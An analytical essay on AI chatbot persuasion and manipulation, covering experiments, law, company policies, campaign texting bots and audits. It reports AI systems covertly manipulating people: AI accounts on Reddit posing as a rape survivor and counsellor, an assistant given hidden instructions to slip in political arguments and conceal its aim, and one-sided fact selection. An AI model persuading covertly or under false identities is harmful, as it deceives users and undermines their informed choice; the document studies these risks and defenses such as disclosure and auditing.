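A chatbot can't avoid framing an issue somehow, but choosing a frame in order to mislead can still be manipulative, and the operator is responsible for that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar argument using the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door.

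A chatbot could be honest while building rapport, restating a user's view and reframing the issue. It might tell a tenant, "My instructions are to argue against rent caps. You've made a serious point that landlords charge whatever the law allows, so you want every apartment capped. Could building new homes also help families stay here?" The tenant would know the chatbot's aim and hear their view restated accurately, followed by a relevant question. The chatbot might persuade fewer people this way, but those it did persuade would know it had been trying to change their minds.

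### A counsellor and a campaign volunteer

A counsellor who helps someone stop smoking openly shares the client's aim and asks about what the client came to discuss. But an amplified reflection, such as calling an irritated client "really furious", is deliberately inaccurate and would probably work less well if the counsellor explained it. The technique is usually acceptable because the client wants the counsellor's help and has ample opportunity to disagree.

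Counselling about medication is harder to judge because the patient may not want the drug. In the 66 sessions with schizophrenia patients, the patients usually voiced the side the therapist had just reflected. If the therapist reflects only the reasons for taking the drug, the patient may agree without properly considering the reasons against it. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so reflecting only one side is a more serious concern here than in a conversation about smoking.

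People know that campaign volunteers usually want something from them. In the immigration experiments, deep canvassers explained their own position only towards the end of the conversation. But their stories were relevant to how people should treat immigrants, and they could have announced their aim at the door without changing much else. Voters could also end the conversation at any time. This looks like persuasion rather than manipulation, though it would be better to tell voters the aim earlier.

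Moral reframing makes the volunteer's case harder to judge. A volunteer who doesn't care about patriotism but makes a patriotic argument for welcoming immigrants resembles Gorin's politician. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a standard for democratic debate that rules out appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept. That seems too strict, because people often need to explain what a policy would mean for somebody with different values. The volunteer can honestly say, "If you care about patriotism, here is a reason to support this." The politician's appeal is manipulative because the politician pretends to share the value.

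A chatbot should be especially careful about claiming to share someone's political values, since it may have none of its own. GPT-4o wasn't careful in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, where it wrote as if it too believed in compassion and fairness.

### A chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average compared with a control conversation, and the effect was still there two months later. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories the chatbot hadn't discussed.

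Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false. The counterevidence was relevant because it addressed the reasons people had given. Disclosure was the weak point, because participants had been told they would talk to a neutral AI.

*Just the facts* later tested whether it matters if people know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 points when people knew. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out that knowing reduces the effect by about 6 points, which would be more than half. Only about 6 percent of participants in the standard procedure said the AI had summarised their belief inaccurately. The chatbot therefore does well on three of the four questions, and its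 success probably doesn't depend much on failing the other one.

A second experiment in *Just the facts* tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 people. A conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8, compared with 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Boissin and colleagues found that such conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tried the approach with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims, and tailoring the arguments to their values worked no better than tailoring the information.

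The original data contained errors. In Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the journal *Science* alerted readers to inconsistent participant screening and extra rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset (2026) has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20 percent and still lasts two months, so the errors don't appear to change the conclusion.

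The same method can also promote conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them. Requiring a model to be truthful is therefore a safeguard, at least for claims that the evidence clearly contradicts.

### False identities on Reddit

In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling users, although the subreddit's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts falsely claimed to be people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier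 posts so that the comments could appeal to them personally.

According to a draft report, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, judging by the "deltas" that users award when somebody changes their view. The comparison wasn't randomised, because human commenters choose which posts to answer. The researchers also didn't test the false identities separately, so nobody knows how much those contributed.

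The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and users were angry. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The arguments may often have been relevant and sound. But a user who believed a rape survivor had written the comment would reasonably give weight to that person's experience, which was invented. Disclosing this would have removed the reason to trust the comment. The case counts as manipulation under both the hidden-influence account and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, regardless of how good the arguments were.

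### True facts from one side

A persuader who uses only true facts can mislead people at least as badly as one who flatters them. Suppose there are ten facts about rent caps, five on each side, and each doubles the odds in favour of its side. An undecided tenant who hears all ten should still be undecided.

If the chatbot mentions only the five facts against caps, each one doubles the odds that caps are a bad idea, taking them from even to 32 to 1. The tenant ends up about 97 percent sure. They have reasoned correctly from each fact but wrongly assumed that the five were a fair sample of the evidence. Flattery, by contrast, might make the tenant feel better about the conversation without changing their opinion. Experiments on sycophantic chatbots and attitude extremity also suggest this difference between one-sided facts and flattery.

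Disclosure helps because a tenant who knows the chatbot will mention only facts against caps would expect to hear some even if the case for caps were strong, so those five facts should sway them much less. This is why people accept selective arguments from a lawyer or a campaign, particularly when they will also hear from the other side. The same selection is much more misleading when it comes from an assistant that seems neutral.

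The anti-conspiracy chatbot was also one-sided, but many of the theories it argued against have little good evidence to leave out, whereas a one-sided argument about rent control can leave out a lot. A useful test is whether the missing facts would matter to the person's decision. Some of the claims a chatbot does include may also be false, since instructions to persuade with information made some models less accurate.

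### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
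3. This causes someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Ordinary rapport and reframing would rarely meet these conditions. A friendly opening or a question about housing supply doesn't usually impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Even if the chatbot misled the tenant about their own view, the tenant might not act on it. Changing their vote would be a decision, but it would be hard to show that one vote on rent control caused significant harm.

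The prohibition fits other cases better. A companion chatbot that used false claims to persuade a sick person to abandon treatment could meet every condition, even if the operator didn't intend the harm, because the law also covers a system's effects. A political chatbot might qualify if it deceived many people into not voting, although lawyers could argue about what counts as significant harm.

### What the laboratories prohibit and test

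AI companies' own rules can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage voting. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions to deceptive or disruptive uses and targeting voters, which allows more ordinary political work. A landlords' group that ran the rent-control chatbot as part of a lobbying campaign would break OpenAI's rules even if everything the chatbot said were true.

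Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also lists a warning sign similar to the fourth question above: influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

Companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks, leaving it to usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

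The 2026 evaluation by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues shows why such tests need more than one measure. When told to use manipulative cues, Gemini 3 Pro used them much more often but was not detectably more persuasive on policy. An evaluator who measured only opinion change would have missed the increase in manipulation, while one who counted only cues might have concluded that the model had become more persuasive. Neither measure would detect manipulation by a chatbot that avoided the listed cues and misled people with carefully selected facts.

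## How often persuasive conversations happen outside experiments

A chatbot can only persuade people who talk with it about the subject, and few people do so outside experiments. In the one large field test of hidden persuasion, eight weeks of arguments inserted into ordinary chats changed attitudes about a tenth as much as a single open conversation.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, and only then can they accept or reject it. Roughly:

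share of people persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

Suppose a landlords' group invites 100,000 voters to talk with its rent-control chatbot. If 1 percent do so and the chatbot changes the minds of 10 percent of them, it has persuaded 100 people. A chatbot that persuaded 15 percent would add 50 people, while getting 2 percent of voters to talk with the original one would add 100. Most experiments measure only how often the chatbot persuades people who talk with it, because they pay people to have the conversation.

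Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used both steps to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Among people assigned to either a chatbot or a video, each raised support for lower college tuition for unauthorised immigrants by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get voters to watch the video or talk to the chatbot.

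| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Facebook-style advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants on a survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

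The chatbot looks cheaper, but the result depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, which cut the video's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people who arrived through the advertisements were less willing to engage with it than the paid participants.

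The advertisement with the $1 reward reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, less than 1 percent, sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing it to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of that length and 57,000 votes. Recruiting paid survey participants costs less per vote, but the site the researchers used has only about 110,000 active American users, and reaching all of them would yield about 5,500 votes.

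### An assistant with a hidden aim

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to start political conversations. It could change the system prompt so that the chatbot raises a political subject itself. Something like this happened in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss, but Velez and colleagues set out to test whether a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

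They built an assistant with the usual features of a commercial one, including web search and voice, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. For four weeks, participants used the ordinary assistant and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. They could also import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used.
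2. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary assistant.
3. For eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.
4. About 81 percent of participants took a final survey, which began with three questions about basic income. Then those in one of the two groups with the ordinary assistant (632 people at the start) had one openly persuasive conversation about it, while everyone else chatted about autumn. They then answered the questions again.

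The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, but only where it fitted. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, for a sentence or two. If a mention in the last paragraph of a reply looked forced, a second model deleted the paragraph before the user saw it.

The researchers chose basic income to give the assistant a good chance to persuade. Few Americans have firm views on it, it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, and AI companies have an evident interest in it as a response to unemployment.

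After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and the result is statistically significant under the one-sided test the researchers had planned. On a hypothetical vote for $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. None of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect. By comparison, the single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

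### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 40 percent of the group had still not encountered the subject, and it came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

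This explains only part of the gap. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as effective as the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found. Dividing the actual shift by 0.51 estimates the average shift among people who heard the argument because of the instruction, assuming the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear it.

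| | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone given the hidden instruction | 0.034 |
| Those who heard the argument because of it | 0.068 |
| The same, among people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The third row suggests that some of the effect had faded before the final survey. But it comes from an unplanned analysis and covers only people who happened to have a suitable conversation the day before. Even in that group, the effect was two-fifths as large as the effect of the open conversation.

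The hidden argument was also short. In a typical conversation that contained it, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the argument in 1.87 conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but the first group's views shifted no more than the second's. The groups differed by only about one short mention, though, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of a hundred mentions.

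The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where open conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. In another test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had a similar hidden instruction to praise social media. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. A hidden instruction can evidently persuade people when they are already discussing the subject at some length.

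The rent-control chatbot also depends on the tenant continuing to talk about rent, because its three moves take three turns. If a user asks for help with a household budget and the assistant adds a remark about basic income, the user has stated no view for the assistant to praise or soften.

Remarks against basic income often began with an acknowledgement of its benefits and then raised doubts, while remarks in favour were usually straightforward arguments for it. The remarks in favour had a larger effect (0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.022 for those against), but they were also more common, so the gentler approach may not explain the difference.

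### What users noticed

People whose assistant had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Their trust in the assistant didn't fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

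Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion could drive customers away. That is plausible, but the evidence is a small drop in stated intentions. The number of messages can't show whether customers would leave either, because the researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week. An annoyed customer of a commercial chatbot could switch to another one for free.

People recognised the open conversation much more easily, rating it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chat about autumn, and it still changed their minds. So a chatbot can persuade without hiding its aim, but it needs people to stay in the conversation, and they may not want to. A model trained to predict people's preferences ranked the assistant's discreet replies above openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages in 67 percent of cases.

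### What a determined company could do

Persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. Opinions on the subject move easily, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant regularly, and they added features that steered people towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, though that would make discovery more likely. It could also train the model to be persuasive instead of relying on a system prompt, or feed it biased sources. Its customers might have used the chatbot for years rather than weeks, and they wouldn't have signed a consent form warning that they might see persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect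 was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasts.

The experiment mainly tested whether a chatbot can bring up a subject and argue about it in passing. It is less informative about a chatbot that waits for users to ask about politics and then gives slanted answers. Assessing that kind of chatbot requires knowing how often users ask about politics.

### How much people discuss politics with chatbots

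Politics makes up a small share of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, or around 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

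The researchers' own assistant saw similar use. About 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3 percent immigration and 0.04 percent abortion.

Polls give a different impression because they count people rather than conversations. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. Many more are likely to come across AI-generated election information in Google's search results.

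These figures are compatible. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 85 in two months. If 0.5 percent of conversations concern elections, that person would have 0.4 of them on average. About one voter in seven could therefore easily ask about an election once or twice while elections remained a tiny share of all conversations. The number of people matters more for persuasion than the share of conversations, because one long conversation can be enough to shift an attitude.

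People who ask a chatbot about an election are already willing to hear its answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters are treating AI tools as nonpartisan researchers. In one example it gives, Claude recommended Karen Bass, the incumbent, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that engaged people's views are usually the hardest to change. This is less reassuring about contests that even engaged voters know little about, such as local primaries and ballot measures. Voters also have the most reason to ask for help with these contests, and in the Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelics, one conversation moved support by more than 10 points.

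### Campaign texting bots

Some campaigns have begun to text voters first and let a chatbot handle the replies. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026), a person nearly always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, one company selling the service, advises its clients to write a single sentence, introduce themselves and then ask a question. It trains the bot on the candidate's own material, such as their website and past remarks.

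The opening question is meant to get the voter talking, like a deep canvasser's question on the doorstep. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, October 2026) that his campaign tries to make people "feel seen and listened to" and that he saw the bots as another way to do it. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and said using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

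Most of the available figures come from the companies that sell the bots. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation per 100 messages. Both claims could be true if the firm texted the same people several times, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations.

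Other figures are also close to 1 percent. Deseret News (2026) reports that a political committee aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to text more than a million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, which led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that told CBS News that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted had responded. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 percent kept talking for an hour or more.

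Chris Taylor, the candidate the Wisconsin bot supported, won by a large margin, but that isn't evidence that the bot helped. If each of the 10,000 conversations had the lasting 5-percentage-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured among paid participants, the bot would have gained Taylor about 500 votes. The true number could be lower, because some people who answer a campaign's text already support the candidate and others write back only to complain.

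None of these campaigns has published a test of whether its bot changed anyone's mind, though a test wouldn't be difficult. A campaign could text a random half of its list and then survey both halves, or check public records to see which half had higher turnout. It would have to count everyone it texted, including those who didn't reply.

The bots may be worth the money even if they persuade nobody, because they record what voters care about. Santalucia said his firm was listening "at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Deseret News that his company reports voters' most common questions and frustrations to the campaign.

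Voters' patience may limit how often these conversations happen. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR that she can't tell who is on the other end. Josh Justice, who heads a company that sells conventional texting, thinks it unethical to use generative AI to talk with voters at all, although he also has a commercial reason to dislike it. Carroll thinks personalised outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI. Some states already require bots to disclose what they are. If he's right, campaigns will need voters to reply even when they know they are talking to a bot.

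### Is real-world AI persuasion missing?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, there should be signs of it by now, and there aren't any. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing towards the side using more AI would have led them to underestimate Republicans. Texting bots got few replies. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have also struggled to find an audience. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

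His explanation is that people in experiments have volunteered their attention, while people elsewhere have not. Several others share this view. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the advantage probably doesn't extend to the real world, though he says it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. In The Spokesman-Review, the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter predicts that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Simon says getting people's attention is the difficult part and persuading them is the "easy" part.

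The evidence on replies supports this explanation well, but the election results support it poorly. Advertisements are not conversations, so the failure of an AI-generated advertisement is little evidence about how well chatbots persuade in conversation. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A texting campaign that gained a few hundred votes, or even a few thousand, would also be undetectable given a four-point polling error. The results are a reason to doubt that AI transformed the midterms, but they don't show that it persuaded nobody.

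The most important uses of AI in the midterms may not be known until 2027 or later, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. It notes that the Trump campaign's work with the data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2016 became clear only in retrospect. But learning that a campaign used a method doesn't show that the method worked.

A stronger reply is that people are using chatbots more. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily. If political questions remain the same small share of chatbot use, more people will have at least one political conversation with a chatbot before each election, and no campaign will have to pay for their attention.

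The other reply, which Velez and colleagues make about their own result, is that a small effect can decide a close election. For example, a state might have 4 million voters, half of whom use a chatbot whose owner favours one candidate. If half of those users preferred the other candidate, and hidden arguments changed 1 percent of their votes, 10,000 people would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so this could overturn a lead of almost 20,000 votes, or about half a percentage point.

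The example's assumptions favor a large effect. It treats the 1-point shift on basic income as real, although the experiment couldn't distinguish that shift from zero, and it assumes that opinions of a candidate in a prominent race are as easy to move. It also assumes that one company could reach half the electorate for weeks without anyone exposing it. Still, some elections are that close, and a company could change the result of one by persuading relatively few people.

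## What helps people notice and resist

People resist a chatbot better when they know that someone may have told it to persuade them. Knowing only that it is an AI seems to make little difference. Both findings come from experiments that randomly varied what people read before the conversation.

### A four-sentence warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present only one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot always argued against a participant's initial view, unless that view was near the midpoint.

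Across both experiments, the warning cut attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). The raw reduction was 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people who got no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain. The evidence that the warning reduces attitude change is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cuts the change in half.

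Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This had no detectable extra benefit, but with about 400 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall detectably, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they stayed open to accurate information. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments couldn't test whether people would still trust a balanced one. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research.

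### Resisting accurate information too

There is some evidence that suspicion also makes good information less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. One of the six misconceptions was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence.

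Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens:

1. a blank waiting screen
2. a notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts
3. a message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the person opposed
4. the same message, with facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen. It fell by 0.93 points among those who saw the third screen and 0.86 among those who saw the fourth. The fourth screen thus reduced persuasion by 28 percent compared with the blank screen (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The general notice made no detectable difference.

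Both versions gave true details about Altman. He had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign and to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and each participant read about the part of his record that would put them off. A politician could use the same tactic to get voters to ignore an accurate chatbot.

Teaching people how language models work may help them resist persuasion more selectively. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave 274 people either a tutorial in which they played a language model in training or a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them to donate to charity, pressed them for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42 percent, a result that only just reached statistical significance. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37 percent of the tutorial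 group would have been.

Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, as we would expect if the tutorial improved their judgment. But the people who agreed to pay may have differed between the groups, and none of the tasks was political.

### The speaker and its aim

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice resembles Orchinik and Rand's warning, but only the warning had a detectable effect. This may be because the topics differed, or because the notice described bias as an accident that developers try to fix, while the warning raised the possibility that someone had a motive.

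Labels that identify a message as AI-generated don't mention motives either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

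Some earlier work suggests otherwise. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But how persuasive people find an argument is a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compares the two kinds of disclosure most directly. The researchers had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only what people saw around it varied.

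| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The instructions included the position the chatbot would defend, its method of persuading with facts, and an order to conceal its aim.

The label probably failed because people already knew what it said. In all three groups, 98 to 99 percent knew they had talked with an AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Even someone who hadn't known would learn little about the arguments from the label. A chatbot with orders to oppose rent caps would carry the same label as one with no orders, so the label, unlike knowledge of the chatbot's aim, gives a tenant no reason to suspect missing evidence.

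Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide something may alarm people more than learning its aim. The researchers also chose issues on which people are easy to persuade, and they warn that the effect may wear off as users get used to such notices.

People's views still shifted by 6 points when they had the instructions in front of them. Forewarning made no detectable difference in the conspiracy-theory experiments, perhaps because facts that can settle a question persuade people regardless of the speaker's motive.

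### Arguing back

People argue less and are more persuaded when they think they are talking to an AI than when they think they are talking to a person, even if a language model writes the replies in both cases. In Tomaino's experiments, participants who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its opinions as "hard-coded and fixed". Tomaino argues that people therefore see little point in arguing with it. Not arguing makes them easier to persuade, because arguing would make them think of reasons for what they already believe.

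Telling participants that the AI could be persuaded reduced its advantage, as did giving them the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage also shrank when participants received a message they couldn't answer, which fits the absence of a label effect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

Given these results, an AI label might make a chatbot more persuasive to someone who would otherwise have taken it for a person. But Boissin and colleagues found that conversations about conspiracy theories worked equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Also, few people have much at stake in Tomaino's example topic, the best time of day to exercise.

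In two other experiments, more arguing accompanied less persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants wrote more and argued more after the strongest message about bias, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's reported more counterarguing after they saw the chatbot's instructions. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to argue, so the arguing may have been a sign of resistance rather than its cause. Tomaino's instruction to persuade the partner comes closer to testing whether arguing causes resistance. If the tenant followed it, they would keep pressing the chatbot to answer the point that landlords charge whatever the law allows.

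### What campaign bots have to disclose

Disclosure rules so far mostly cover whether the speaker is an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system. According to NPR, campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. A New Jersey proposal would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information.

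As NPR describes them, the state rules don't cover the bot's instructions or what the campaign does with the replies, which some campaigns use to shape later messages. Because the rules apply to campaigns, they also wouldn't cover a company that slanted its own general-purpose assistant.

Disclosing a campaign chatbot's instructions can reduce its influence even when voters know whom it represents. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr introduced their chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and disclosing its instructions still halved its effect. A rule could require campaigns to give voters a short, accurate summary of their bots' instructions. Josh Justice, the texting executive who objects to these bots, told NPR that campaigns should at least reveal immediately that the bot is there to persuade.

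Campaigns have little reason to volunteer the instructions they give their chatbots, because people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The AI label alone had no such effect. A campaign could also describe its instructions misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

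### Auditing a chatbot for slant

Users see only their own conversations, which makes a gradual slant hard to notice. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden arguments made people only slightly more suspicious of their assistant. Yet in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, people who talked with a liberal or conservative model were more likely to adopt opinions that matched its bias.

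Checking facts would not be enough to catch this. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions even when the information was accurate. An auditor would have to look at what the chatbot selects, for example in the following way:

1. Write a fixed set of requests. Some should ask directly about rent caps, some should ask for each side's best case, and some should be ordinary tasks such as planning a household budget.
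2. Send them every week through the app that the public uses, since a test through a developer's connection could miss the company's system prompt. Use accounts that have expressed different political views.
3. Ask raters who don't know the date of each answer to record which arguments it contains and whether it restates the user's view accurately.
4. Compare the results with those from earlier weeks and from other chatbots, in case events in the news have changed everyone's answers.

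Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's answers about rent caps used to mention that caps protect existing tenants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 50 percent, the auditor would need about 390 answers from before the change and 390 from after it, which a computer program could easily handle.

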